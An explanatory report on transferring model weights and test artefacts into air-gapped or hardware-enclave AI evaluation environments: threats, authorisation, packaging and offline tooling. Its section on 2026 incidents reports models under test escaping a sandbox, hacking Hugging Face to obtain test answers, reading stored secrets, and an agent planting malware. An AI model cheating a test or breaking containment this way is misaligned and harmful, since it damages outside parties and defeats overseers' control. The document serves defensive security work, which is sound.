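# Moving model weights and evaluation artefacts into isolated AI safety-testing enclaves

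## What is moved, where it goes and why the environment is isolated

An AI safety evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer or will help someone build a weapon. Usually the organisation running the test (the evaluator) sends questions over the internet to the organisation that owns the model (the developer), and the developer's servers send back the model's answers. Some evaluations can't run that way because the questions or the model must be kept secret, or because the model might attack whatever it can reach. These run in an isolated enclave, a computing environment cut off from outside networks or shielded from the people who operate the machines. Someone has to bring the model and the test into the enclave and take the results out, and each transfer could let something harmful in or something secret out.

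### What crosses the boundary

The most valuable item is the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored as ordinary files, so anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough processors can run the model without asking the developer, or train it further until its safeguards are gone.

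A developer can keep model weights in one guarded place, which also means a thief can take them whole. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer's know-how, by contrast, as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are also very large. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models growing beyond trillions of parameters, and one trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

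A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, sometimes with the extra data needed to resume training. Developers save many checkpoints during a training run, so a test of "the model" is always a test of one particular checkpoint. An evaluator who receives the wrong one will measure a different version of the model.

Evaluation artefacts are everything besides the weights that a test needs or produces. Datasets of test questions, test code and software images (packaged copies of the programs a machine needs, ready to run) go into the enclave, and logs and scores come out. The weights also need inference code, which feeds text to the model and computes its answer. Developers often keep parts of this code secret too.

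Transfers use two tools from cryptography throughout, hashes and encryption keys. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Two organisations can therefore check that they hold identical copies of a two-terabyte file by comparing one line of text. An encryption key is a secret value that unlocks scrambled data. If a courier loses an encrypted drive that was carried without its key, whoever finds the drive cannot read the data.

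### Two kinds of isolated enclave

An isolated, or "air-gapped", network is a group of computers with no connection to outside networks. According to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, the standard way to move data across the gap is to carry it on removable media such as a USB drive. This kind of enclave protects against threats that travel over a network, whether an outside attacker trying to get in or a model inside trying to get out.

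The most detailed public design for one is a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They set out to protect models from the best-resourced state operations, which they picture as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. Their network has no external connections at all, and within it they wall off a smaller zone for the machines that touch the weights directly. (They call this zone a "weight enclave", but it is part of an isolated network and has nothing to do with the hardware kind.)

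An air gap gives little protection against the people who work inside it. An administrator with full access to the machines can read what is on them, so Thiergart and colleagues add deep background checks and a rule that nobody enters the protected area alone. If the isolated network belongs to the evaluator, the developer has to trust the evaluator's staff with its weights.

A hardware enclave is a protected region of a processor whose memory is encrypted so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask and colleagues identify two risks from the operator, who could look at the data on the computer or pretend to run the agreed program while running a different one. Memory encryption addresses the first risk, and attestation, a signed statement from the processor identifying its software, addresses the second. To defeat both protections, the operator and the chip's manufacturer would have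 to collude. Enclaves suit tests in which the developer won't show its weights and the evaluator won't show its questions, because both can send their secrets into a machine that neither can look inside.

Encrypted memory doesn't cut a machine off from the network, however. In the design that Trask and colleagues tested, the weights and questions arrive over encrypted connections, and neither party can rely on the software inside until its outbound messaging has been removed or tightly restricted. A hardware enclave keeps secrets from the machine's operator, but an isolated network is the more natural choice for containing a model that is trying to escape. An evaluator can use both by putting processors with encrypted memory in an air-gapped room.

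### Why isolate a test at all

The oldest reason to isolate the environment is to keep test questions secret. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well because it has seen them before. This problem, known as contamination, is common. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and a 2026 study in which score inflation grew with both the amount of contamination and the size of the model. An evaluator who tests through the developer's own servers gives the developer every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator cannot check, and an accidental leak into a later training run does the same damage as a deliberate one. Some questions are also hazardous in themselves, because writing a good test of whether a model understands nerve agents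 requires knowledge of nerve agents.

Developers also worry about theft of their weights, which RAND calls the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. A stolen copy goes on working, and the developer can't disable it. The version under test may also be more dangerous than the one on sale. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US government's testing centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, under agreements that also support testing in classified environments.

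Until the summer of 2026, the risk that a model under test might attack outside systems was mostly theoretical. That July, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work in order to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026), in its disclosure of 21 July, said the models ran in a "highly isolated environment", which had no direct internet access but was linked to an internal service for installing software. The models still reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They also used accounts on four other services along the way.

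According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the models reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face breach a day later. By then Hugging Face had reported the breach to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They had also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. A monitoring tool had raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue.

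In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further cases on the same day in early August, including an agent that had faked identities to plant malware.

Several security specialists concluded that such tests need a real air gap. OpenAI's environment was a sandbox, kept separate by software rather than physical distance. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth (2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*) that it was never truly sealed off because it had a permitted link for downloading software. Khlaaf, who used to audit the kind of systems found in nuclear power plants, pointed out that such plants often physically disconnect theirs. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University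 told Gold (2026, *What went wrong*) that an air gap might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into its network, instead of running the test in the cloud. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach (2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*) that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". Accenture sells security services, which is a reason to discount Sidhu's view somewhat, but Khlaaf and Ji have no such stake and their comments support the same conclusion.

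OpenAI's own remedy does not go that far. Its August plan puts high-risk model code in sandboxes behind two independent layers of network controls, and isolates, restricts or replaces the services that the code can still reach. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator that helped investigate the incident, called focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra said the agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they still want to cheat, will look for any remaining holes. Cotra would rather see models that have no motive to cheat.

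That objection applies most strongly to sandboxes, where a single unknown software flaw can open a path to the internet. An air gap leaves no connection for such a flaw to open. But files still have to go in and results have to come out, so much of the security problem moves to the transfer.

### What can go wrong in each direction

| Direction | Threat | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound | Malicious code in a model file, dataset or software image | An attacker's program runs inside the enclave, next to the weights and the test questions |
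| Inbound | Altered weights | The evaluator tests a different model from the one the developer trained, perhaps one with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour |
| Inbound | Contaminated data | Planted or corrupted test items distort the scores or manipulate the model |
| Outbound | Stolen weights | The thief can run the model indefinitely and strip out its safeguards |
| Outbound | Leaked test questions | Later models train on them, and high scores stop meaning much |
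| Outbound | Leaked hazardous knowledge | Logs carry dangerous instructions, written by a model with its safeguards off, to people who should not have them |

The table's inbound rows overlap because a file that looks like plain data can run code. The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Text can also do harm without running code if someone has written it to mislead the model that reads it. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data isolated until it has passed both automated screening and human review, but they concede that even the best available detection methods would fail against a sophisticated attacker.

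Thiergart and colleagues propose physically limiting how fast data can leave the zone that holds the weights, so that theft of the weights fails even if every other defence has failed. The limit works because weights run to terabytes. It cannot protect a test question that fits on one line or a dangerous recipe that fits on a page or two, because any limit that lets the scores out would let these out too.

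### The steps of a transfer

Before a transfer to an isolated network, the developer and the evaluator decide that the weights have to move, and a named person on each side authorises it. The developer then assembles a package containing the chosen checkpoint, the inference code and any software that the test would otherwise download. It writes a manifest listing every file with its size and hash, encrypts the package, and sends the keys by a separate route. A courier carries the encrypted drives to the site, or the sender pushes the files through a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. The files arrive in a staging area, a separate system outside the enclave, where the evaluator's staff recompute the hashes, compare them with the manifest, confirm who sent the package and search it for malicious code. Files that pass go into the enclave, and the staff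 run a few prompts with known answers to check that the model behaves as it did at the developer's site. After the evaluation, reviewers read the logs and scores and release only what both sides have agreed may leave, sometimes through a cross-domain system, which controls and checks data passing between networks with different levels of trust. Finally, the evaluator erases or destroys the copies of the weights and the drives that carried them. With a hardware enclave, the order differs because both parties check the attestation before sending in their encrypted weights and questions.

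## Deciding whether the weights must move, and who authorises it

Moving the weights creates a second copy of the model that the developer no longer controls, so it makes sense only when no alternative will do. The evaluator can instead test the model through the developer's interface, send staff to the developer's premises, or use a hardware enclave that both organisations control. None of these gives the evaluator a copy it can read. The choice depends on what the test has to do to the model and on who may see the test questions.

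### Routes that avoid handing over a copy

Testing through the developer's interface is inexpensive and can involve more than sending questions and reading answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses a scale with three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each word, and can let the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small dataset. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. A developer can offer grey-box access over the internet without handing over the weights. However, the developer then sees the evaluator's fine-tuning examples as well as its questions, and the evaluator has to trust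 the developer about which checkpoint is answering.

The evaluator's staff can work directly with the weights on the developer's premises, using machines that the developer guards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for the most sensitive information, which a company would share on site with a few members of the audit team under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The weights don't move, but the evaluator must bring its test questions to the developer's building and trust the developer's hardware to run them. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. It judges the top two levels not yet feasible.

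In double-blind evaluation, a jointly controlled hardware enclave keeps each side's secrets from the other. The weights may still be moved, but only in encrypted form. Both parties must agree beforehand on exactly what software the enclave will run, so the method suits a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended investigation in which researchers keep changing their tools.

### Which tests need the weights

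Many tests need only the model's answers. An evaluator can use the interface to check whether a model will help plan a cyberattack, or whether a cleverly worded request gets past its safeguards.

Other tests examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can read these for clues to what the model is doing, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes, which is called steering. Both require software that runs alongside the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. An evaluator might fine-tune a model to learn what a thief could get out of a stolen copy, because fine-tuning may draw out answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

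Even these tests don't always require the evaluator to hold a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues classify fine-tuning and a partial view of the activations as grey-box access, so a developer could provide both as a service.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | Must the evaluator receive the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions, attacking safeguards | The developer's interface | No, unless the questions are too secret to send |
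| Fine-tuning | A way to train the model further | No, if the developer runs the training and may see the data |
| Reading or steering activations | Software running alongside the weights | No, if the developer's premises or a hardware enclave will do |
| Repeating a test offline, months later | A fixed copy of one checkpoint | Yes, unless the evaluator can rely on the developer to preserve it |
| Asking classified questions | A model running on a classified system | Yes, unless the developer can run it on such a system |

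Offline reproducibility matters because the model behind an interface can change without notice. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts the model and the software around it. A second evaluator who repeats a test through the interface may therefore be testing a different system. A copy held by the evaluator and identified by its hash stays the same. It can settle a dispute about an earlier result, but it won't reveal much about the current product, because customers will be using the updated model.

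### How much risk each kind of access adds

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out how much more dangerous it is to open up a model's internals than to let an evaluator ask questions. Their Access–Risk Matrix, which grew out of three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individual experts, sets types of access against security risks and rates most combinations low, medium or high. Their summary counts six types of access and their main text seven, while the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. They name seven categories of risk, and add weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome. These are the ratings for asking questions and for reading or changing the model's internals:

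| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation (altering the model, for example to plant a hidden trigger) | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
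| Credential compromise (stolen passwords or keys) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence (access that outlasts the agreed period) | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |

A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. It isn't an estimate of how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do, and Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative. Keeping the weights in-house doesn't remove the risk of theft, since a competitor can ask a model a vast number of questions and train an imitation on the answers. Still, read access to a model's internals is rated high for both theft and accidental exposure. Hurel and colleagues cite LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

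For anyone planning a transfer, it is odd that "reading internals" has no rating for access persistence. An evaluator working on a developer's server loses access when their password expires. The developer can't revoke access to a copy on the evaluator's isolated network, so anyone who can reach that copy can keep running it until someone deletes it.

Hurel and colleagues also list controls by risk and assign responsibility for them. The developer supplies the technical measures against theft, such as hardware enclaves and systems that block exports, and shares the rest with the evaluator, including staff screening, session logs and a contractual duty to destroy data. Throughout the list, the developer is responsible for every technical control, the two share nearly all the others, and the evaluator is solely responsible for none. This division works when the test runs on the developer's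 machines. Once the weights are on the evaluator's isolated network, the evaluator has to operate the technical controls because the developer can't reach them. The list also has no controls specifically for model manipulation, even though the matrix rates that risk high for anyone who can change the internals.

The matrix covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only private evaluators and independent researchers. It leaves out government testing, where classified questions and isolated networks are most likely to come up. Google supported the project and staff from leading developers took part in the workshops, so readers might suspect that the matrix gives more weight to a developer's fear of theft than to an evaluator's need to inspect a model's internals. However, Hurel and colleagues do argue that restricted access makes evaluations worse.

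### What governments have said about moving models

Public documents about government testing mostly promise access and don't mention weights. The exception is the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), which is no longer in force. It directed the Energy Department to develop ways of testing whether AI models add to nuclear and radiological risks, and required the department's facilities to be able to run both classified and unclassified tests. It also called for "technical and legal tooling" for the "rapid and secure transfer" of models to those facilities, including companies' proprietary models. The department had to complete its initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at the right level of classification, and to test fine-tuned versions where appropriate.

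In June 2026, President Trump rescinded that memorandum and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum includes plans for an AI test range and for exchanges of data and models across "multiple enclaves", but the exchanges are for joint work by military, intelligence and other security agencies. It has no equivalent of the clause on transferring proprietary models to the Energy Department for testing.

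The department's National Nuclear Security Administration had started testing Anthropic's models before the 2024 memorandum. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the agency began testing in April 2024 whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and the pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, and it prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. A model can't normally answer questions inside such an environment unless its weights are there, so a copy of them very probably moved. It isn't clear whether that copy was on the agency's computers or Amazon's, and Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings.

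The wording of the May 2026 agreements is vaguer. NIST announced that its testing centre, CAISI, had signed them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow classified testing but don't guarantee it, though Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported it as settled. Neither source mentions weights. NIST writes that developers "provide CAISI with models", which could mean sending files or opening an account for it.

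President Trump's June 2026 executive order for a classified review, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also refers only to access. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and rules out a mandatory licence. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the White House said it had finished the detailed framework by its August deadline, but it had not released the framework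 when five Democratic senators asked for a public version.

A classified benchmark makes a transfer more likely, because officials can't type classified questions into an ordinary commercial interface. A transfer could also use up some of the 30 days. The 2024 memorandum's time limit started only once the model was available at the right classification level. If the new limit starts when the developer hands over the files, each day staff spend copying and checking them leaves one less day for testing.

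### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model needs no such negotiation, because its developer has already published the weights. The Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are testing Chinese open-weight models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting. A European Commission spokesperson said the research centre had held no talks with the Chinese developers about special access or licensing, and that it runs the models on its own protected infrastructure. The two bodies also plan to build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, a project the European Commission (2026) announced in July.

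ENISA had a much harder time with a closed model. In late May 2026, Anthropic proposed giving it access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, and US restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks (Bloomberg, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, but it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

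An evaluator with open weights can keep its test questions private, fine-tune the model and repeat the test at any time. It still has to check the files before they enter an enclave. The US review reportedly excludes open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in August that officials were considering whether to include them. The government can download these models anyway, but only after their release, when a bad result can no longer prevent anyone from obtaining the weights.

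### Who signs, and for what

When a closed model's weights have to move, the transfer should require dual authorisation, meaning that two people must approve it independently. That way, no single employee who is careless, bribed or deceived can send the weights out. The natural approvers are a named owner at the developer, who answers for the weights, and a named owner at the evaluator, who answers for the enclave. The evaluator's owner is agreeing to let outside files onto a protected network and to guard something a hostile government might want to steal, and should refuse if the evaluator can't do both safely. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to undergo a mandatory security assessment before they get any access. The developer can enforce dual authorisation by setting up its systems to release the decryption key only after both owners have approved.

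The two owners should sign the same written record. It needs to identify the checkpoint by its hash, because a name like "the May version" could refer to several files. It should also state where the weights will go, who may handle them, which tests the evaluator will run and whether the evaluator may fine-tune the model.

The transfer also needs a time limit. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, but these won't stop a copy from running on the evaluator's isolated network. The record therefore has to state when the model will be shut down, which person will do it, and who can agree to an extension.

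The owners also need to agree on what will happen to every copy before anyone makes one. A single transfer can leave weights on the courier's drives, in the staging area, on the enclave's servers and in its backups, and fine-tuning creates altered versions that the developer has never seen. The record should include whether the evaluator will erase, return or keep each copy, and for how long. The developer has an obvious reason to want no copies left, but an evaluator may want to keep one so it can repeat its tests. The developer should also know before the transfer that classified testing limits these options, because a drive that has been connected to a classified network generally can't go back to a company's ordinary offices.

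## Assembling a package that runs without a network

Once both owners have signed, the developer and the evaluator have to gather everything the test will need, because nobody inside an isolated network can download a missing file. If they forget one software library, they have to approve, carry in and check a second delivery before the test can go ahead.

### What goes into the package

The weights take up nearly all the space in the package. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because its files are public. A copy on Hugging Face has 118 files totalling 1.56 TB, 96 of which contain weights. The others include a 7-kilobyte configuration file, several short Python programs that prepare text and images for the model, and the licence. An evaluator would also need software to run the model and a test to run on it.

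| Item | Purpose | What to watch for offline |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The model itself | The model won't load properly if one file is missing |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure to the software | It must match the checkpoint |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model reads | The wrong version can garble the input without causing an error |
| Inference server | Loads the weights and answers requests | New models often need a particular version |
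| Drivers | Let the operating system use the GPUs, the processors that run the model | Staff install them on the machine itself, outside any software image |
| Software images | Package programs with their libraries | Many download more files when they start |
| Test code | Sends the questions and records the answers | It may also download files when it starts |
| Datasets | Hold the questions and reference answers | The evaluator may deliver them separately so that the developer never sees them |
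| Grader models | Score answers that simple code can't mark | They need weights and GPUs of their own |
| Licences | Permit the copying and use of everything else | Some commercial software checks its licence online |

Software versions cause a lot of trouble with new models. When *Ling-2.6-1T*, a trillion-parameter open model, came out, the official version of one inference server had a bug in a feature that speeds up the model's output. In the model card, the developer recommends installing its own patched copy from the web. An evaluator who packed the official version could not get the patch from inside the enclave. The package should therefore contain the exact build that the developer used and every library it depends on.

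Grader models are easy to overlook because many tests reach them over the internet. The developers of Qwen3.8, another large open-weight model of 2026, say they used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge one of their published benchmarks and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge two others. Both graders are closed models, so an evaluator can't simply pack a copy. The usual substitute would be an open-weight grader, but it may mark more strictly or more generously, so its scores won't be comparable with published ones. The evaluator can measure the difference beforehand by having both graders mark the same answers to questions that aren't secret.

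Licences need less work. The licence for Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* requires every copy of the model to include the licence text, and it exempts internal use from the commercial conditions. For a closed model, the agreement between the developer and the evaluator sets the terms for copying and use.

### Why ordinary AI software fails offline

Most AI software is designed to run with a network connection. *AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments* (damocelj, 2026), a post on Microsoft's technical blog, explains that software images for running language models usually contain the inference server but not the weights. The server downloads the weights when it starts, which keeps the image small and lets people use it with many models. On an isolated network, the download fails and the model does not load.

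Software can still try to use the network when the files it needs are already on disk. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the company's widely used download library checks its website for a newer version of a file even when the latest one is already on the machine. By default it waits 10 seconds for a reply before using the local copy. The HF_HUB_OFFLINE setting turns these requests off and makes the software report an error immediately if a file is missing. The company's libraries also send usage data by default, but a separate setting turns this off.

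NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* splits the work into two phases. On a connected machine, staff log in with their credentials and run the software image with a command that downloads the model into a local folder. They can then turn the download into a self-contained folder for transfer. On the isolated machine, they point the same image at that folder and start it with no outbound network access and no access keys. The keys must be left out because, as damocelj warns, a leftover NVIDIA key makes the software try to connect to NVIDIA's servers. Leaving them out also gives a model inside the enclave one less secret to find.

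The connected machine should have the same type of GPU as the isolated one. NVIDIA offers several versions of a model for different hardware, and its software can choose one automatically based on the machine it runs on. If staff prepare the package on a different GPU, they may carry in the wrong version. Microsoft's example uses matching GPUs for this reason. Drivers are a separate task, and damocelj calls setting up GPUs on an isolated system complex and time-consuming even with good documentation. Microsoft installs and maintains the drivers for its cloud customers, but this doesn't help evaluators who run their own isolated machines.

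Both companies wrote their instructions for customers who download models, so a developer with secret weights should change the procedure. Its staff can collect the public software on a connected machine, carry it to the protected network that holds the weights, and assemble the package there, which keeps the weights off any machine with internet access. Microsoft's example also relies on a computer that can reach both the internet and a shared folder used by the isolated system. That may suit a bank protecting its customers' data, but an evaluator with a real air gap can't have such a computer.

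### Rehearsing before shipping

The two sides should rehearse on a disconnected copy of the enclave before anything leaves the developer's premises. *Hermetic docker images with Hugging Face machine learning models*, a blog post by the engineer ashishb, recommends a smaller version of this check, running an offline image before deploying it in case it lacks something. The rehearsal machine should be newly installed, because a used machine may have an old copy of a file missing from the package. Staff should physically disconnect it, start everything from the package alone and run a short version of the whole test, including the grading. They should also log every attempted outside connection, since some fail silently and just slow the test down.

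Secrecy makes the rehearsal harder, because the evaluator may not want the developer to see its questions and the developer won't want to send its weights early. Each can use a stand-in for what the other is withholding. The developer can run its real model on harmless sample questions in the evaluator's format, which shows whether the weights load and fit in memory. The evaluator can run its real test on a small open-weight model, which shows whether the test code and graders work offline. Neither rehearsal runs the real test on the real model, so new problems may still appear in the first hours inside the enclave.

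### How large the package is

The size of the weights is simple to calculate:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and 1 TB at 8 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8, which is called quantisation, means rounding every parameter more coarsely.

A checkpoint that lets someone resume training is much larger, because it includes the working data of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a size of 14 bytes per parameter for Adam, a common optimiser: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for two running averages that Adam uses to decide the next adjustment. For a trillion-parameter model, that is 14 TB. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also puts a resumable checkpoint at at least seven times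 the size of the 16-bit model.

An industry benchmark for storage systems gives similar figures. The largest checkpoint in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* is 18 TB. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* puts the largest model at 1.25 trillion parameters, or about 14 bytes per parameter. Other optimisers, such as Muon, need less space. Muon keeps one running average where Adam keeps two, which at the same precision would bring the checkpoint down to about 10 TB. Moonshot used Muon for an earlier trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2, according to Willison (2025) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*.

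Evaluators rarely need the optimiser's data. It matters for resuming the developer's own training run, which can become unstable without it, as Sun and colleagues explain. Querying the model and reading its activations require only the weights. Fine-tuning can start with a fresh optimiser, but the enclave's machines then need enough memory to hold its data. Unless the test involves resuming the original run, the developer should leave the other 12 TB out of the package, which also reduces the amount of data that could be stolen.

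The formula matches the published sizes of real models well at 16 and 8 bits, and less well at 4. The figures for Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) come from *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, vLLM's setup guide for its inference server. Those for GLM-5 (744 billion parameters) come from Willison's *GLM-5* (2026). For Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives 1.56 TB for Moonshot's official release, the same size as the copy on Hugging Face.

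| Model | Precision | Size by the formula | Published size | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 16-bit | 1.49 TB | 1.51 TB | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 16-bit | 4.80 TB | 4.89 TB | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 | 8-bit | 2.40 TB | 2.50 TB | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 | 4-bit (NVIDIA format) | 1.20 TB | 1.45 TB | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit | 1.40 TB | 1.56 TB | 11% |

The 4-bit files are larger than expected because these formats also store scaling factors for small groups of weights, and developers usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The vLLM guide gives the 16-bit size of Qwen3.8 as 4.45 TiB. A tebibyte (TiB) is about 10% larger than a terabyte, so someone who confuses the two could buy a drive that is too small.

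Precision also determines how much hardware the enclave needs. According to the vLLM guide, Qwen3.8 runs on 24 of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs at 16 bits, 16 at 8 bits and 8 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version is easier to fit in a small enclave, but its weights differ from those of the higher-precision versions, so the model may behave a little differently. Organisations other than Qwen made the 4-bit versions in the guide, and Red Hat's also has some of the model's components removed. The signed record should therefore state the precision, and the evaluator should normally test the version that the developer plans to release.

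### Shards and multiple checkpoints

Developers split large sets of weights into numbered files called shards. Most of Kimi K3's 96 shards are about 17 GB. If a shard arrives damaged, staff can copy it again without recopying the other 1.5 TB. The inference server needs all of the shards, however, and it uses an index to find which shard contains each part of the model.

Training checkpoints are less convenient to package. During training, the model and the optimiser's data are spread over many GPUs, and Han and colleagues describe each GPU saving only its own part. A run on thousands of GPUs can therefore leave thousands of files, arranged for a cluster that the evaluator doesn't have. The developer should convert them into ordinary weight files before packing, and compute the hashes for the manifest afterwards, because conversion changes the files.

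Some tests need several checkpoints, for example to compare a model before and after safety training or to find out when a dangerous ability appeared. Five 16-bit checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model take up 10 TB, and five resumable ones 70 TB. The evaluator has to carry, check, store and erase all of it. Switching between checkpoints also takes time. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 took about nine minutes to load in vLLM's test, and about five with faster settings. At the same speeds, the 16-bit version would take between 17 and 31 minutes.

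Sun and colleagues found a way to save storage during training, but evaluators should avoid it. Because some layers change more than others, their tool can save only some of the layers each time and later combine layers from different checkpoints into one. In one experiment it took the odd layers from one checkpoint and the even layers from the next, which halved the storage. Models that finished training from these combined checkpoints scored within three points of the originals on five benchmarks. That's good enough for recovering from a crash, but the combined checkpoint never existed during the original training run, so a safety test of it wouldn't test any version the developer trained.

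### Tests that need the outside world

Agentic tests are the hardest to pack. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, and even an ordinary programming task can involve installing packages, reading websites and logging in to other services. While developing its own testing tools, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it's hard to predict which tools an agent will need. AISI's test framework, Inspect, can also download or build software images at the start of a test, so staff need to prepare those in advance.

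The evaluator can supply software packages from a mirror, a local copy of a public repository. A mirror needs no outside connection, but a complete copy of a large repository may take up more space than the model. A proxy fetches packages from the internet on request, and according to GitLab (2026), a flaw in one let a model out during OpenAI's July incident.

To build a smaller, partial mirror, the evaluator can run the test on a connected machine with a model that is already public, log every package it installs, and copy those packages and their dependencies. A more capable model may solve the task differently and try to install a package that the mirror lacks. The test code should log these failed requests so that the evaluator doesn't mistake a missing package for a lack of ability.

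Websites need a similar approach. *UniACE* (2026) converts live web-search tasks into offline ones by collecting the pages listed in the original dataset and building a keyword index that the agent can search. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how well agents predict world events, uses stored news articles and hides those published after the simulated date. Sometimes plain files are enough. The agents in *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) had no internet access, so their working environment already contained the data they would normally have fetched from online services.

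The package needs a working imitation of any service that acts on the world. If the task is to send an email, the evaluator can set up a fake mail server and check its logs to see whether the agent sent anything. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this over asking the model. A survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), describes "mock worlds" of invented websites, company documents and emails, in which evaluators can plant fake secrets or malicious instructions. It also covers tests in which a language model simulates the outside service, so that an agent can try to delete records or transfer money without doing any harm. For these tests, the package must also include the language model that simulates the service.

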